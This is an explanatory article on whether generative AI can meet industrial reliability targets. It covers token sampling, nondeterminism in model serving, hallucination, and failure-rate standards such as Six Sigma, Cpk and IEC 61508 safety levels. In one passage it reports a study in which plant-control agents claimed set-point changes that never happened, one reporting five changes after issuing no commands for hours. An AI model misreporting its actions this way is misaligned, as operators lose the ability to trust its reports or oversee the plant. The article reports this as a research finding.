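# Can generative AI meet the reliability that industry demands?

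## Why is generative AI asked to be 100 percent reliable?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images or actions by drawing from a probability distribution learned from data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Industrial firms began to ask in early 2023 what these models could do for them, and that June the market research company IDC published advice for firms that wanted to start early. IDC's *GenAI in an Industrial Environment* (2023) states that the outputs of generative AI, like those of any other methodology that serves industry, "must be 100% reliable".

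IDC supported the requirement with two ideas from measurement science. Repeatability means getting the same result when the same input is run again under the same conditions. Reproducibility means getting the same result when the operator, equipment or site changes. A gauge that gives three different diameters for one shaft is useless on a production line, and a firm that rejects such gauges will naturally expect the same consistency from its software. But both ideas concern only consistency, and a consistent instrument can still be wrong. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is perfectly repeatable. A plant also needs outputs that meet the specification, which states in writing what is acceptable for the task. An output that violates the specification is a failure, and 100 percent reliability, taken literally, means no failures ever occur.

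IDC did not claim that anyone could deliver 100 percent reliability. In the same article, it concedes that avoiding "hallucinations" (plausible but false outputs) entirely is challenging, and that proving a generative model reliable can be too. It recommends cleaning the training data, having people rate the outputs, testing the model on set scenarios and deliberately awkward ones, and monitoring it in service. These measures reduce or count failures, but because of how the models work, none would eliminate failures or show that they had been eliminated.

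### How a language model produces an output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. Generating a paragraph takes a few hundred repetitions of this process.

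Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one round with invented numbers. A customer-support system has received a message about a refund, and its toy vocabulary holds four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability q_i is

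q_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)),

where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature controls how evenly they spread over the candidates:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
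| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder makes the draw with a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. The system therefore looks up the order in about two runs out of three and denies the request in about one run out of fifty. Lowering the temperature makes that denial much rarer but not impossible. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting most software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

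The model repeats this draw for every token. Each selected token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one unlikely token early on can change all the text that follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of only twenty tokens. Nobody can check them all, as an engineer sometimes can with the input combinations of a small interlock circuit.

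### Why two runs can differ

The most obvious cause of varying outputs is the random draw of each token, which is also the easiest to remove. A pseudo-random number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, and greedy decoding uses no random numbers. In practice, though, even a model at temperature zero is often not perfectly repeatable.

A model can give different answers to the same request because computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the fast routines that run these models choose the order according to how many requests they are processing together, and that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher. The paper describes this effect both in live services and offline.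 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, named varying server load as the primary reason that nearly all hosted models give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests at the same time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that this matters mainly for tokens with middling probabilities. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 shift significantly between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 barely shift.

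Engineers can fix this too, but the fix makes the software slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for the model-serving software SGLang that uses arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size. The mode slows SGLang by about 34 percent on average, compared with the 61.5 percent that Thinking Machines Lab had reported for its own version. The slowdown may be worthwhile for a firm that needs the same answer to the same question.

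Repeatable decoding only helps, though, when the input is the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing, and many industrial systems add retrieved documents, sensor readings and the time of day to whatever the user typed. In a running plant the readings change from second to second, so the model seldom receives the same input twice. Repeatability also doesn't make an answer correct. If the highest-scoring token begins a false statement, greedy decoding will produce that statement every time.

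Tan, Schoch and colleagues' *Generative AI*, an introduction from the research arm of the automation company ABB, defines hallucination as generating wholly or partly inaccurate information without any indication of the inaccuracy, and attributes it to the technology's "stochastic nature". Randomness is at most part of the explanation. Random sampling can make a model give an improbable wrong answer instead of a probable right one, but a model whose probabilities favour the wrong answer will hallucinate even without randomness. Randomness also isn't needed to explain IDC's example of a model that is trained on pictures of product defects and generates convincing pictures of defects that do not exist.

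Hallucinations are awkward for industry because nothing in the output reveals them. A broken sensor often produces a flat line or an impossible value, whereas a language model's false sentences are as fluent as its true ones. Colin Masson of the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, writing in Foundry Management & Technology's *Putting Generative AI to Work in the Plant* (2025), calls this "the persuasive lie" and warns that a confident wrong answer about a safety procedure, an operating limit or a chemical mixture could be catastrophic. He recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches passages from the company's approved documents and the model then words an answer from them. He adds that the model is still not 100 percent accurate, because it can misread the question.

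### Three uses with different stakes

Masson's warning concerns the worst cases, but the stakes in much industrial work are far lower. How much a failure matters depends largely on what checks the output goes through before it affects machinery. In some uses, a person reads the output and decides what to do. In others, engineers review and test it before it goes into service. In a few, the output changes the state of a plant within seconds.

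Answering staff questions is the mildest of these. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance chatbot that Bosch has run on an active production line for more than eight months. A typical question concerns a welding station that keeps producing scrap even after someone has replaced the electrodes. The software looks for similar past incidents, and the model writes the next troubleshooting steps with links to the source documents. Of 10,664 answers, users flagged 529, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, or 3.75 percent of the total. Nobody checked the answers that users had not flagged, so the true error rate may well be higher.

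The error rate can vary greatly with the conditions of use, and a technician dealing with a stopped production line at night will not always phrase a question well. In a study of another troubleshooting assistant, *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026), the share of wrong answers rose to 36 percent when the operator's question was inaccurate or lacked context, and exceeded 50 percent when both were true.

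Yet Bosch required an accuracy of only 0.7 from its chatbot. A wrong suggestion usually wastes some of a technician's time, so a tool that is right most of the time can still be worth having. The same tool would need a much higher threshold if it answered questions about how to isolate a machine from its power supply.

The second use is producing engineering artefacts, such as drawings, test plans and above all code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These industrial computers read sensors and switch motors and valves in a fixed, repeating cycle. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes an ABB system that turns a plant's written requirements into control diagrams. Using OpenAI's GPT-5, the system made 98.6 percent of the connections for the control strategy correctly on 65 test sections covering ten types of plant. It got 5 of 173 alarm settings wrong, either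 by missing a value in the requirements or by inventing one.

An engineer still has to check each diagram, which the researchers estimate takes a median of 43 minutes per section. They leave this time out of their headline saving of 94 to 96 percent of human labour because hand-drawn diagrams need checking too. If checking time is included for both methods, their figures give a saving of roughly 63 to 72 percent. That is still large, but it depends on the engineer noticing the invented alarm value.

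Some errors are hard to notice by reading the code. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper needs longer than the wait, the lift rises without the workpiece. Successful compilation, which means that the toolchain accepts and builds the program, is also weak evidence that the program is correct. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote 301 control programs. Of these, 96.7 percent compiled, but only 84.4 percent matched a reference program's outputs at every cycle.

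The model samples at random only while it writes the program. The controller then executes a fixed text, as repeatably as any other program, so a mistake in that text becomes a systematic failure, one that is built into the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The gripper program would pass IDC's tests of repeatability and reproducibility as long as the gripper was equally slow each time.

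Generative AI has the least room for error when it acts on a running plant, because every decision is a new output and no one reviews it first. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tried this on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. They gave language-model agents (models that can issue commands as well as text) a goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, and let them change set-points, the target values for the plant's controllers. Ordinary code with fixed limits checked every command before it could take effect. The agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The code blocked 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a set-point that was off limits for that run. Some of these blocks were to be expected, since the researchers had not told the agents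 which set-point they were allowed to use.

More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported set-point changes that had never happened. In one of these runs, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. An operator relying on those messages would have believed that the agent was actively controlling the plant.

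Results like these help explain why some in the industry want people to keep making the most important decisions. Gil Cohen, whose company Imubit sells a rival kind of AI model to refineries and chemical plants, wrote in Control Global's *The next decade of industrial process modeling* (2025) that language models have a fundamental reliability flaw, and that he did not expect operators to let them make mission-critical decisions on their own until researchers fixed it. Cohen has a product to sell, but Joo and Kim, who have none, also conclude that an agent should act on industrial equipment only through a safety layer that is independent of the agent.

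A single figure of 100 percent suits these uses poorly. Bosch settled for 70 percent where errors mattered little, and even the standards for safety equipment allow a stated rate of dangerous failures. But IDC's sentence raises two questions that a firm has to answer before it relies on a generative model: whether such a system can achieve zero failures and, if not, what standard would make sense instead.

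## What failure rates do industrial standards tolerate?

Factories, chemical plants and aircraft makers decided how much failure to tolerate long before generative AI existed. Where their standards set a numerical limit, it is above zero, ranging from one failure in ten to one in a billion depending on what can go wrong and what the engineers count.

### Defective parts

Six Sigma, a quality programme that Motorola introduced in the 1980s, counts failures in defects per million opportunities (DPMO):

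DPMO = 1,000,000 × defects / (units × opportunities per unit).

A figure for defects per million opportunities (DPMO) means little unless the reader knows what the firm counted as an opportunity, which can be anything that could go wrong with a unit. Bosch's maintenance chatbot gave 400 confirmed wrong answers out of 10,664, or about 37,500 DPMO if each answer is one opportunity. If Bosch instead treated each answer as ten statements, any of which could be wrong, 400 wrong statements would give only about 3,750 DPMO.

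The Six Sigma target is 3.4 DPMO, and it comes from the bell curve, or normal distribution. Suppose that a machine cuts shafts whose diameters vary around an average with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and that the customer accepts any diameter within 6σ of the target. If the average is exactly on target, about two shafts in a billion fall outside the limits, according to NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute. Motorola's engineers assumed that the average would drift as tools wore and materials changed, and by convention they allowed 1.5σ for it. After such a drift, one limit is 4.5σ away from the average and the other 7.5σ. If Z is the distance from the average in standard deviations, the chance of a defect is

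P(Z > 4.5) + P(Z < −7.5) ≈ 0.0000034 + 0.00000000000003 ≈ 3.4 × 10^-6,

or 3.4 per million. The allowance for drift makes the tolerated rate about 1,700 times higher than the name "six sigma" would suggest.

Critics, including the statistician Donald Wheeler, have dismissed the 1.5σ shift as arbitrary. Some allowance is reasonable, though, because a drift of that size can go unnoticed for a while. A factory that checks four parts at a time typically raises an alarm when their average strays by three standard errors, which for four parts is 1.5σ, so each check has an even chance of missing a 1.5σ drift. This doesn't show that every process drifts by that amount, and a firm can measure its own drift.

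Car makers more often use the process capability index, Cpk, which compares the distance to the nearer limit with the spread of the process:

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ,

where USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits and μ is the process average. A Cpk of 1 puts the nearer limit 3σ away. At 1.33 it is 4σ away, and a centred process makes about 64 defective parts per million. At 1.67 it is 5σ away and the rate is about 0.6 per million. If the process is well off centre, almost all the defects fall on one side and these rates halve. Quality America's *Interpreting a process capability chart* explains the margin above 1 as room for small shifts that nobody detects, which is the same reasoning as Motorola's.

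*Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, quotes the thresholds from QS-9000, a set of American car makers' requirements from the 1990s. A stable process needed a Cpk of at least 1.33, and an unstable but predictable one needed a Ppk of 1.67. The two indices differ only in how they estimate σ. Cpk uses the spread within small groups of parts made close together, whereas Ppk uses the spread of all the parts, including any drift between groups.

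The choice between Cpk and Ppk can determine whether a process meets a threshold. Steiner and his co-authors analyze the diameters of 100 shafts, all within the limits. The Cpk was 1.71, above the higher threshold, but the Ppk was 1.32, below the lower one. If the diameters followed a bell curve, the Cpk would imply about 0.2 defects per million and the Ppk about 50. Steiner and his co-authors prefer Ppk because a customer receives all the variation, whatever its source.

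Measurements of 100 good shafts can support a claim about defects per million because they show how far each shaft was from failing, and engineers can use the bell curve to estimate the rate of failures they haven't seen. NIST cautions that the usual indices assume a normal distribution. Most outputs of a generative model provide no comparable measurement. A maintenance instruction is right or wrong, and a hundred right ones don't show how close any of them came to being wrong.

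### Gauges

A defect rate also depends on the instrument that finds the defects, so car makers and their suppliers study the gauge before they trust it. In a typical study, three people each measure the same ten parts two or three times. The spread of one person's repeated readings gives the figure for repeatability, and the spread between people gives the figure for reproducibility. Both are standard deviations, so they combine by their squares:

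σ_gauge = √(σ_repeatability² + σ_reproducibility²)

σ_total = √(σ_gauge² + σ_parts²).

The analyst then divides σ_gauge by σ_total. The *Measurement Systems Analysis* manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group gives the usual limits. A result below 10 percent is acceptable, and one above 30 percent is not. In between, the decision depends on how much the measurement matters and what a better gauge would cost. If repeatability is 3 microns, reproducibility is 4 and the parts vary by 12, the gauge's variation is 5 microns out of a total of 13, or 38 percent, so the gauge fails.

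IDC cited both properties to support 100 percent reliability, but the engineers who measure them do not expect perfection. A gauge can pass even if it never gives exactly the same reading twice. When the verdict is pass or fail, as it would be for a generated instruction, a study compares several inspectors' verdicts with one another and with an agreed answer. A firm measuring a model's error rate needs a similar check on its own experts, because they will not always agree about which answers are wrong.

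### Zero defects

The closest industrial equivalent of IDC's demand is "zero defects", a slogan that Philip Crosby made famous. Crosby worked on quality for the Pershing missile programme in the early 1960s and set out the case for zero defects in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He defined quality as conformance to requirements, so zero defects meant delivering what the firm had agreed to, every time. He objected to acceptable defect levels because they lead staff to see errors as normal, and he argued that preventing errors costs less than scrap, rework and warranty claims.

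Crosby meant zero defects as an attitude for managers to instil, not as a prediction that a factory would never make a bad part. The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that even the attitude did harm when managers turned it into a slogan for the workforce. He believed that most defects come from the system of work, which only management can change, so urging workers to do better only makes them resentful. The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo offered a more practical defence of zero defects. He made zero a realistic target for a particular mistake by designing fixtures and sensors that prevent it or catch it at once, such as a jig that will not accept a part the wrong way round.

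Car makers have written both ideas into their rules. IATF 16949, the industry's quality standard, requires suppliers to have a process for mistake-proofing. It also sets the acceptance level at zero defects when inspectors judge a sample of parts as good or bad, so a single bad part in the sample fails the batch. A batch can still pass with bad parts in it. If 1 percent of a large batch is defective, a random sample of 50 will contain no defects about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

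### Safety functions

Unlike a bad shaft, which costs money, a failed emergency shutdown can kill people. The general standard for emergency shutdown equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. A basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the safety function must cut the power and stop the blade within one second.

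How reliably it must do so depends on how bad the injury would be and how often people lift the cover. IEC 61508 has four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and the guide assigns the blade SIL 2. Each level has two ranges of tolerated failure rates, because some safety functions act far more often than others. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) distinguishes three modes. In low-demand mode, a function acts only when needed, at most once a year, as with a household smoke alarm. In high-demand mode, it is needed more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

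| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The standard itself, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), confirms that the figures at the bottom of each column, 10^-5 per demand and 10^-9 per hour, are the lowest targets that anyone may claim for a single safety system. The draft third edition that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote keeps both limits. Secondary sources sometimes confuse the columns. For example, Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions* prints the per-demand ranges under the heading "per hour". By those figures,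 a SIL 3 system could fail dangerously every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, or as often as every six weeks. The correct hourly figures are 10,000 times stricter.

For a low-demand function, the rate of accidents depends on how often the emergency arises as well as on how often the function fails. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC's explanation, gives the formula

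hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

If a vessel overheats once every ten years and its shutdown fails on five of every thousand demands, which is within SIL 2, the hazard rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or one accident in 2,000 years. This multiplication is valid only if the fault that causes the overheating doesn't also disable the shutdown. When demands are frequent, one will soon follow any failure of the safety function, so the hazard rate is close to the rate at which the function fails.

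All these figures count only dangerous failures. A shutdown system that stops the plant for no reason has also failed, and the failure is expensive, but it leaves the plant in a safe state. A system can therefore meet SIL 3 and still cause frequent needless shutdowns. SIL 4, the top level, is uncommon. In IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, IEC (2003) tells engineers to avoid needing a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. They should first consider changing the process or adding other protection.

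American and European aviation regulators set a similar figure. They require any failure condition that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about 10^-9 per flight hour or less. They derived this from the accident record, in which airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no single aircraft could demonstrate such a rate. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

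### Why software cannot qualify on its error rate alone

Engineers can measure how often relays fail from wear because thousands of identical ones are in service. Each fails at an unpredictable moment, but the average rate is steady, and engineers can calculate the rate for a whole circuit from the rates of its parts. IEC calls these random hardware failures. Systematic failures, like that of the gripper program, stop only when someone changes the design, the manufacture or the procedures, so loading the same program onto a new controller would not fix the problem.

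Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. IEC states that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead requires developers to write down the safety requirements, use techniques suited to the SIL, test each stage and control every later change. Someone sufficiently independent must assess the result. A manufacturer that has met all the requirements may then claim the target failure rate for the safety function. The software's part of that claim rests on the quality of the work and doesn't require a measured failure rate.

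Aviation takes a similar approach. Its software standard, DO-178C, has five levels with progressively longer lists of objectives, and no list includes a failure rate.

A program with a hidden flaw does fail at some rate in use, and testers can estimate that rate. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), highly recommends statistical testing to demonstrate numerical reliability. But it treats the results as support for a case that rests mainly on examining how the software works and how its developers built it. Without a robust justification of that kind, inspectors should accept no claim better than about three failures in ten demands. Even with one, ONR considers 10^-4 failures per demand the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system, which is ten times higher than IEC's limit.

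By the definition in IEC 61511, a generative model's errors are systematic failures, although they look random because the same question may get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. No component has degraded. The model, the decoder and the way people use them produce the bad answer, and only a change to one of these will make it rarer or prevent it. A supplier who showed that a model failed in only 1 of every 100,000 emergencies would have reached the SIL 4 range but would not have satisfied the standard. An assessor would also want to see the requirements, the design records and the reasons for expecting the same failure rate in the next 100,000 emergencies.

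### The targets side by side

The targets use different units, and a model that meets one can miss another once the units are converted. For example, a model that adjusts a plant once a minute and meets the Six Sigma target of 3.4 failures per million decisions would fail about 0.0002 times an hour, or once every seven months. If every failure were dangerous, that would be 20 times too often for SIL 1, the lowest safety level. To qualify, the model would have to fail less than once in six million decisions.

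| Target | What counts as one unit | Tolerated failures per million units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero defects (a management aim) | Part or task | 0 |
| Six Sigma, with the 1.5σ shift | Opportunity for a defect | 3.4 |
| Cpk of 1.33, centred process | Part | About 64 |
| Cpk of 1.67, centred process | Part | About 0.6 |
| SIL 1, low demand | Demand on the safety function | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 2, low demand | Demand on the safety function | 1,000 to 10,000 |
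| SIL 3, low demand | Demand on the safety function | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 4, low demand | Demand on the safety function | 10 to 100 |
| ONR's best claim for one computer-based safety system | Demand on the safety system | 100 |
| SIL 1, high demand or continuous | Hour of operation | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2, high demand or continuous | Hour of operation | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3, high demand or continuous | Hour of operation | 0.01 to 0.1 |
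| SIL 4, high demand or continuous | Hour of operation | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | Flight hour | About 0.001 |

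## What does reliability mean when outputs are drawn from a distribution?

Software engineers settled on a definition of reliability decades before language models existed, and it already allowed for chance. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability that a program operates without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapted the definition to language models. They replaced the stated time with a stated number of tasks, because a language model, unlike a pump controller, works only when someone gives it something to do. In symbols,

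R(n, π) = the probability that the model succeeds on all of the next n tasks,

where the tasks arrive at random according to π. The symbol π stands for the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in actual use. A task can consist of several messages with one purpose, such as a technician's whole exchange about one stopped machine.

The operational profile matters because the same model can be reliable in one workplace and unreliable in another. Suppose a maintenance assistant gives wrong answers to 2 percent of clear questions and 30 percent of vague ones. On a day shift that asks nine clear questions for every vague one, its failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048, or about 5 percent. On a night shift where half the questions are vague, the same model fails on 16 percent. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with its own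 profile, so its score is a good guide to reliability only if those questions resemble the ones users will ask.

### How small failure rates add up

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that one task drawn from the operational profile ends in failure. If the result of one task has no bearing on the next, the model succeeds on two tasks in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and on n tasks with probability

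R(n, π) = (1 − p)^n.

A model that succeeds on 99 percent of tasks has only a 36.6 percent chance of completing 100 of them without a failure.

| Success rate per task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Bosch's maintenance chatbot, with its confirmed error rate of 3.75 percent, would have about a 2 percent chance of giving 100 correct answers in a row. If the failure probability per task is above zero, the chance of a flawless record falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows, so 100 percent reliability over an unlimited number of tasks is impossible. For a fixed number of tasks, a firm can work out the failure probability it needs. A 99 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure requires a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per task.

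The formula depends on the tasks being independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider this reasonable when each task starts in a new session with no memory of the last one. They exclude agents because an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. People still often apply the formula to the steps of one long job, multiplying 99 percent by itself once for every command.

The estimate of 36.6 percent assumes that steps fail independently, and it can be badly wrong if they don't. An agent that runs a 100-step job 100 times and fails on 1 percent of all the steps has 100 failures. If the failures are independent, about 37 runs will have none. If the agent always fails at the same step, perhaps one that requires converting bar to pascals, every run contains a failure. If it misreads the goal in one run and gets all 100 steps wrong, the other 99 runs are clean. The success rate per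 step is 99 percent in all three cases. An agent may also detect that a command has failed and repeat it, so the failure doesn't spoil the job. For a long job, 36.6 percent is therefore a first guess that needs checking against complete runs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that better models would let the chance of failure depend on the state in which the previous step left the system.

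### Which input arrives and which output the model draws

A single failure probability for a generative model combines two sources of randomness. The operational profile describes how likely each input is, and the model samples its output from a probability distribution that depends on the input.

Two systems that sort maintenance tickets can both be 90 percent accurate but fail in different ways. A patchy system always fails on the same tenth of the tickets, perhaps those with a certain abbreviation, and always succeeds on the rest. An erratic system has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each ticket, regardless of what the ticket contains.

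| | Patchy system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a new ticket | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success on ten new tickets in a row | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| Chance that ten attempts at one random ticket all succeed | 90% | 34.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Nobody could tell the two systems apart on new tickets, but an engineer would treat them differently. Testing each kind of ticket once is enough to find the kind that the patchy system gets wrong, and the firm can then send those tickets to a person. The erratic system's failures aren't confined to one kind of ticket, but a second attempt will often succeed where the first failed. The patchy system's failure rate also depends on the operational profile. If a new supplier uses the awkward abbreviation on every ticket, the patchy system's failure rate on that supplier's tickets rises from 10 percent to 100 percent,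 while the erratic system's stays at 10 percent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about accuracy, and they offer a measure that does separate the two systems. They run each task several times and record s, the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is s(1 − s), which is largest, at 1/4, when s is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

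outcome consistency = 1 − 4s(1 − s) = (2s − 1)².

The score is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The patchy system has s = 1 on most tickets and s = 0 on the others, so it scores 1 on every ticket. The erratic system has s = 0.9 on every ticket, so it scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

Those are the scores after a great many runs. With only five runs per ticket, many tickets would succeed all five times by chance, and the erratic system would score about 0.71 on average. The measure needed one correction before publication. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first version gave zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, until four readers independently reported the mistake.

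Real models fall between the two extremes. The evaluation group METR times human experts on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, which would put the agent's outcome consistency between 0.67 and 0.81.

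Six runs cannot establish that an agent always succeeds. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent on a task would pass all six about 53 percent of the time, so it probably fails some of the tasks in the "always" group occasionally. Still, the split shows that much of the failure had little to do with chance, because the agent consistently succeeded at some tasks and consistently failed at others that take a person a similar amount of time.

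### Would identical outputs be enough?

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model more consistent by removing random sampling. The same input can still produce different outputs, because rounding can vary between runs and change the scores the model uses to choose each token.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

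Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation in outputs to changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server is handling at once. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can add up whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. Many engineers had instead blamed the parallel cores because they may finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order, but this explanation is inadequate, since the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

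Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The lab then replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvement.

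The slowdown has since shrunk, although not for everyone. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that a single request for a repeatable answer could slow down a whole server. Their server generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the slower routines then applied to all of them. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in groups of fixed size for the requests that need repeatable answers, and discards any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept most of the fast routines and fixed only the settings that vary with the batch. Their version took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard software, whereas the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took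 between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long.

Those built-in modes can also fail to produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the software divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but all four showed mismatches in every category with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A mismatch may not change the text, and the researchers don't regard every one as a bug. But a firm that needs identical outputs cannot assume that a "deterministic" mode will provide them for its own model. Qin and colleagues also wrote their own serving program, with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons.

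Reproducibility, which means getting the same result on different equipment, is harder to achieve than repeatability on one installation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a reasoning model's accuracy under greedy decoding varied by up to 9 percent depending on the batch size and the number and type of processors. Xin and colleagues promise identical outputs only for the same model on the same installation with the same settings.

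### Repeatable errors

Making a model's outputs perfectly repeatable would not make it fail less often. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of server load. With the standard software, changing the load changed the text of the solution on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. In SGLang's deterministic mode, none of the text changed. The model answered 93.6 percent of the problems correctly in that mode and got the same 84 wrong each time. Its accuracy with the standard software was practically the same, between 93.7 and 94.0 percent.

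For example, an engineer can make the erratic ticket-sorting system repeatable without lowering its temperature. LMSYS explains that SGLang can derive the random numbers from a fixed seed for each request. Each ticket then always gets the same result, which is right for about nine tickets in ten and wrong for the rest. The system is now patchy instead of erratic. Its outcome consistency has risen from 0.64 to 1.0, but it fails on just as many new tickets as before.

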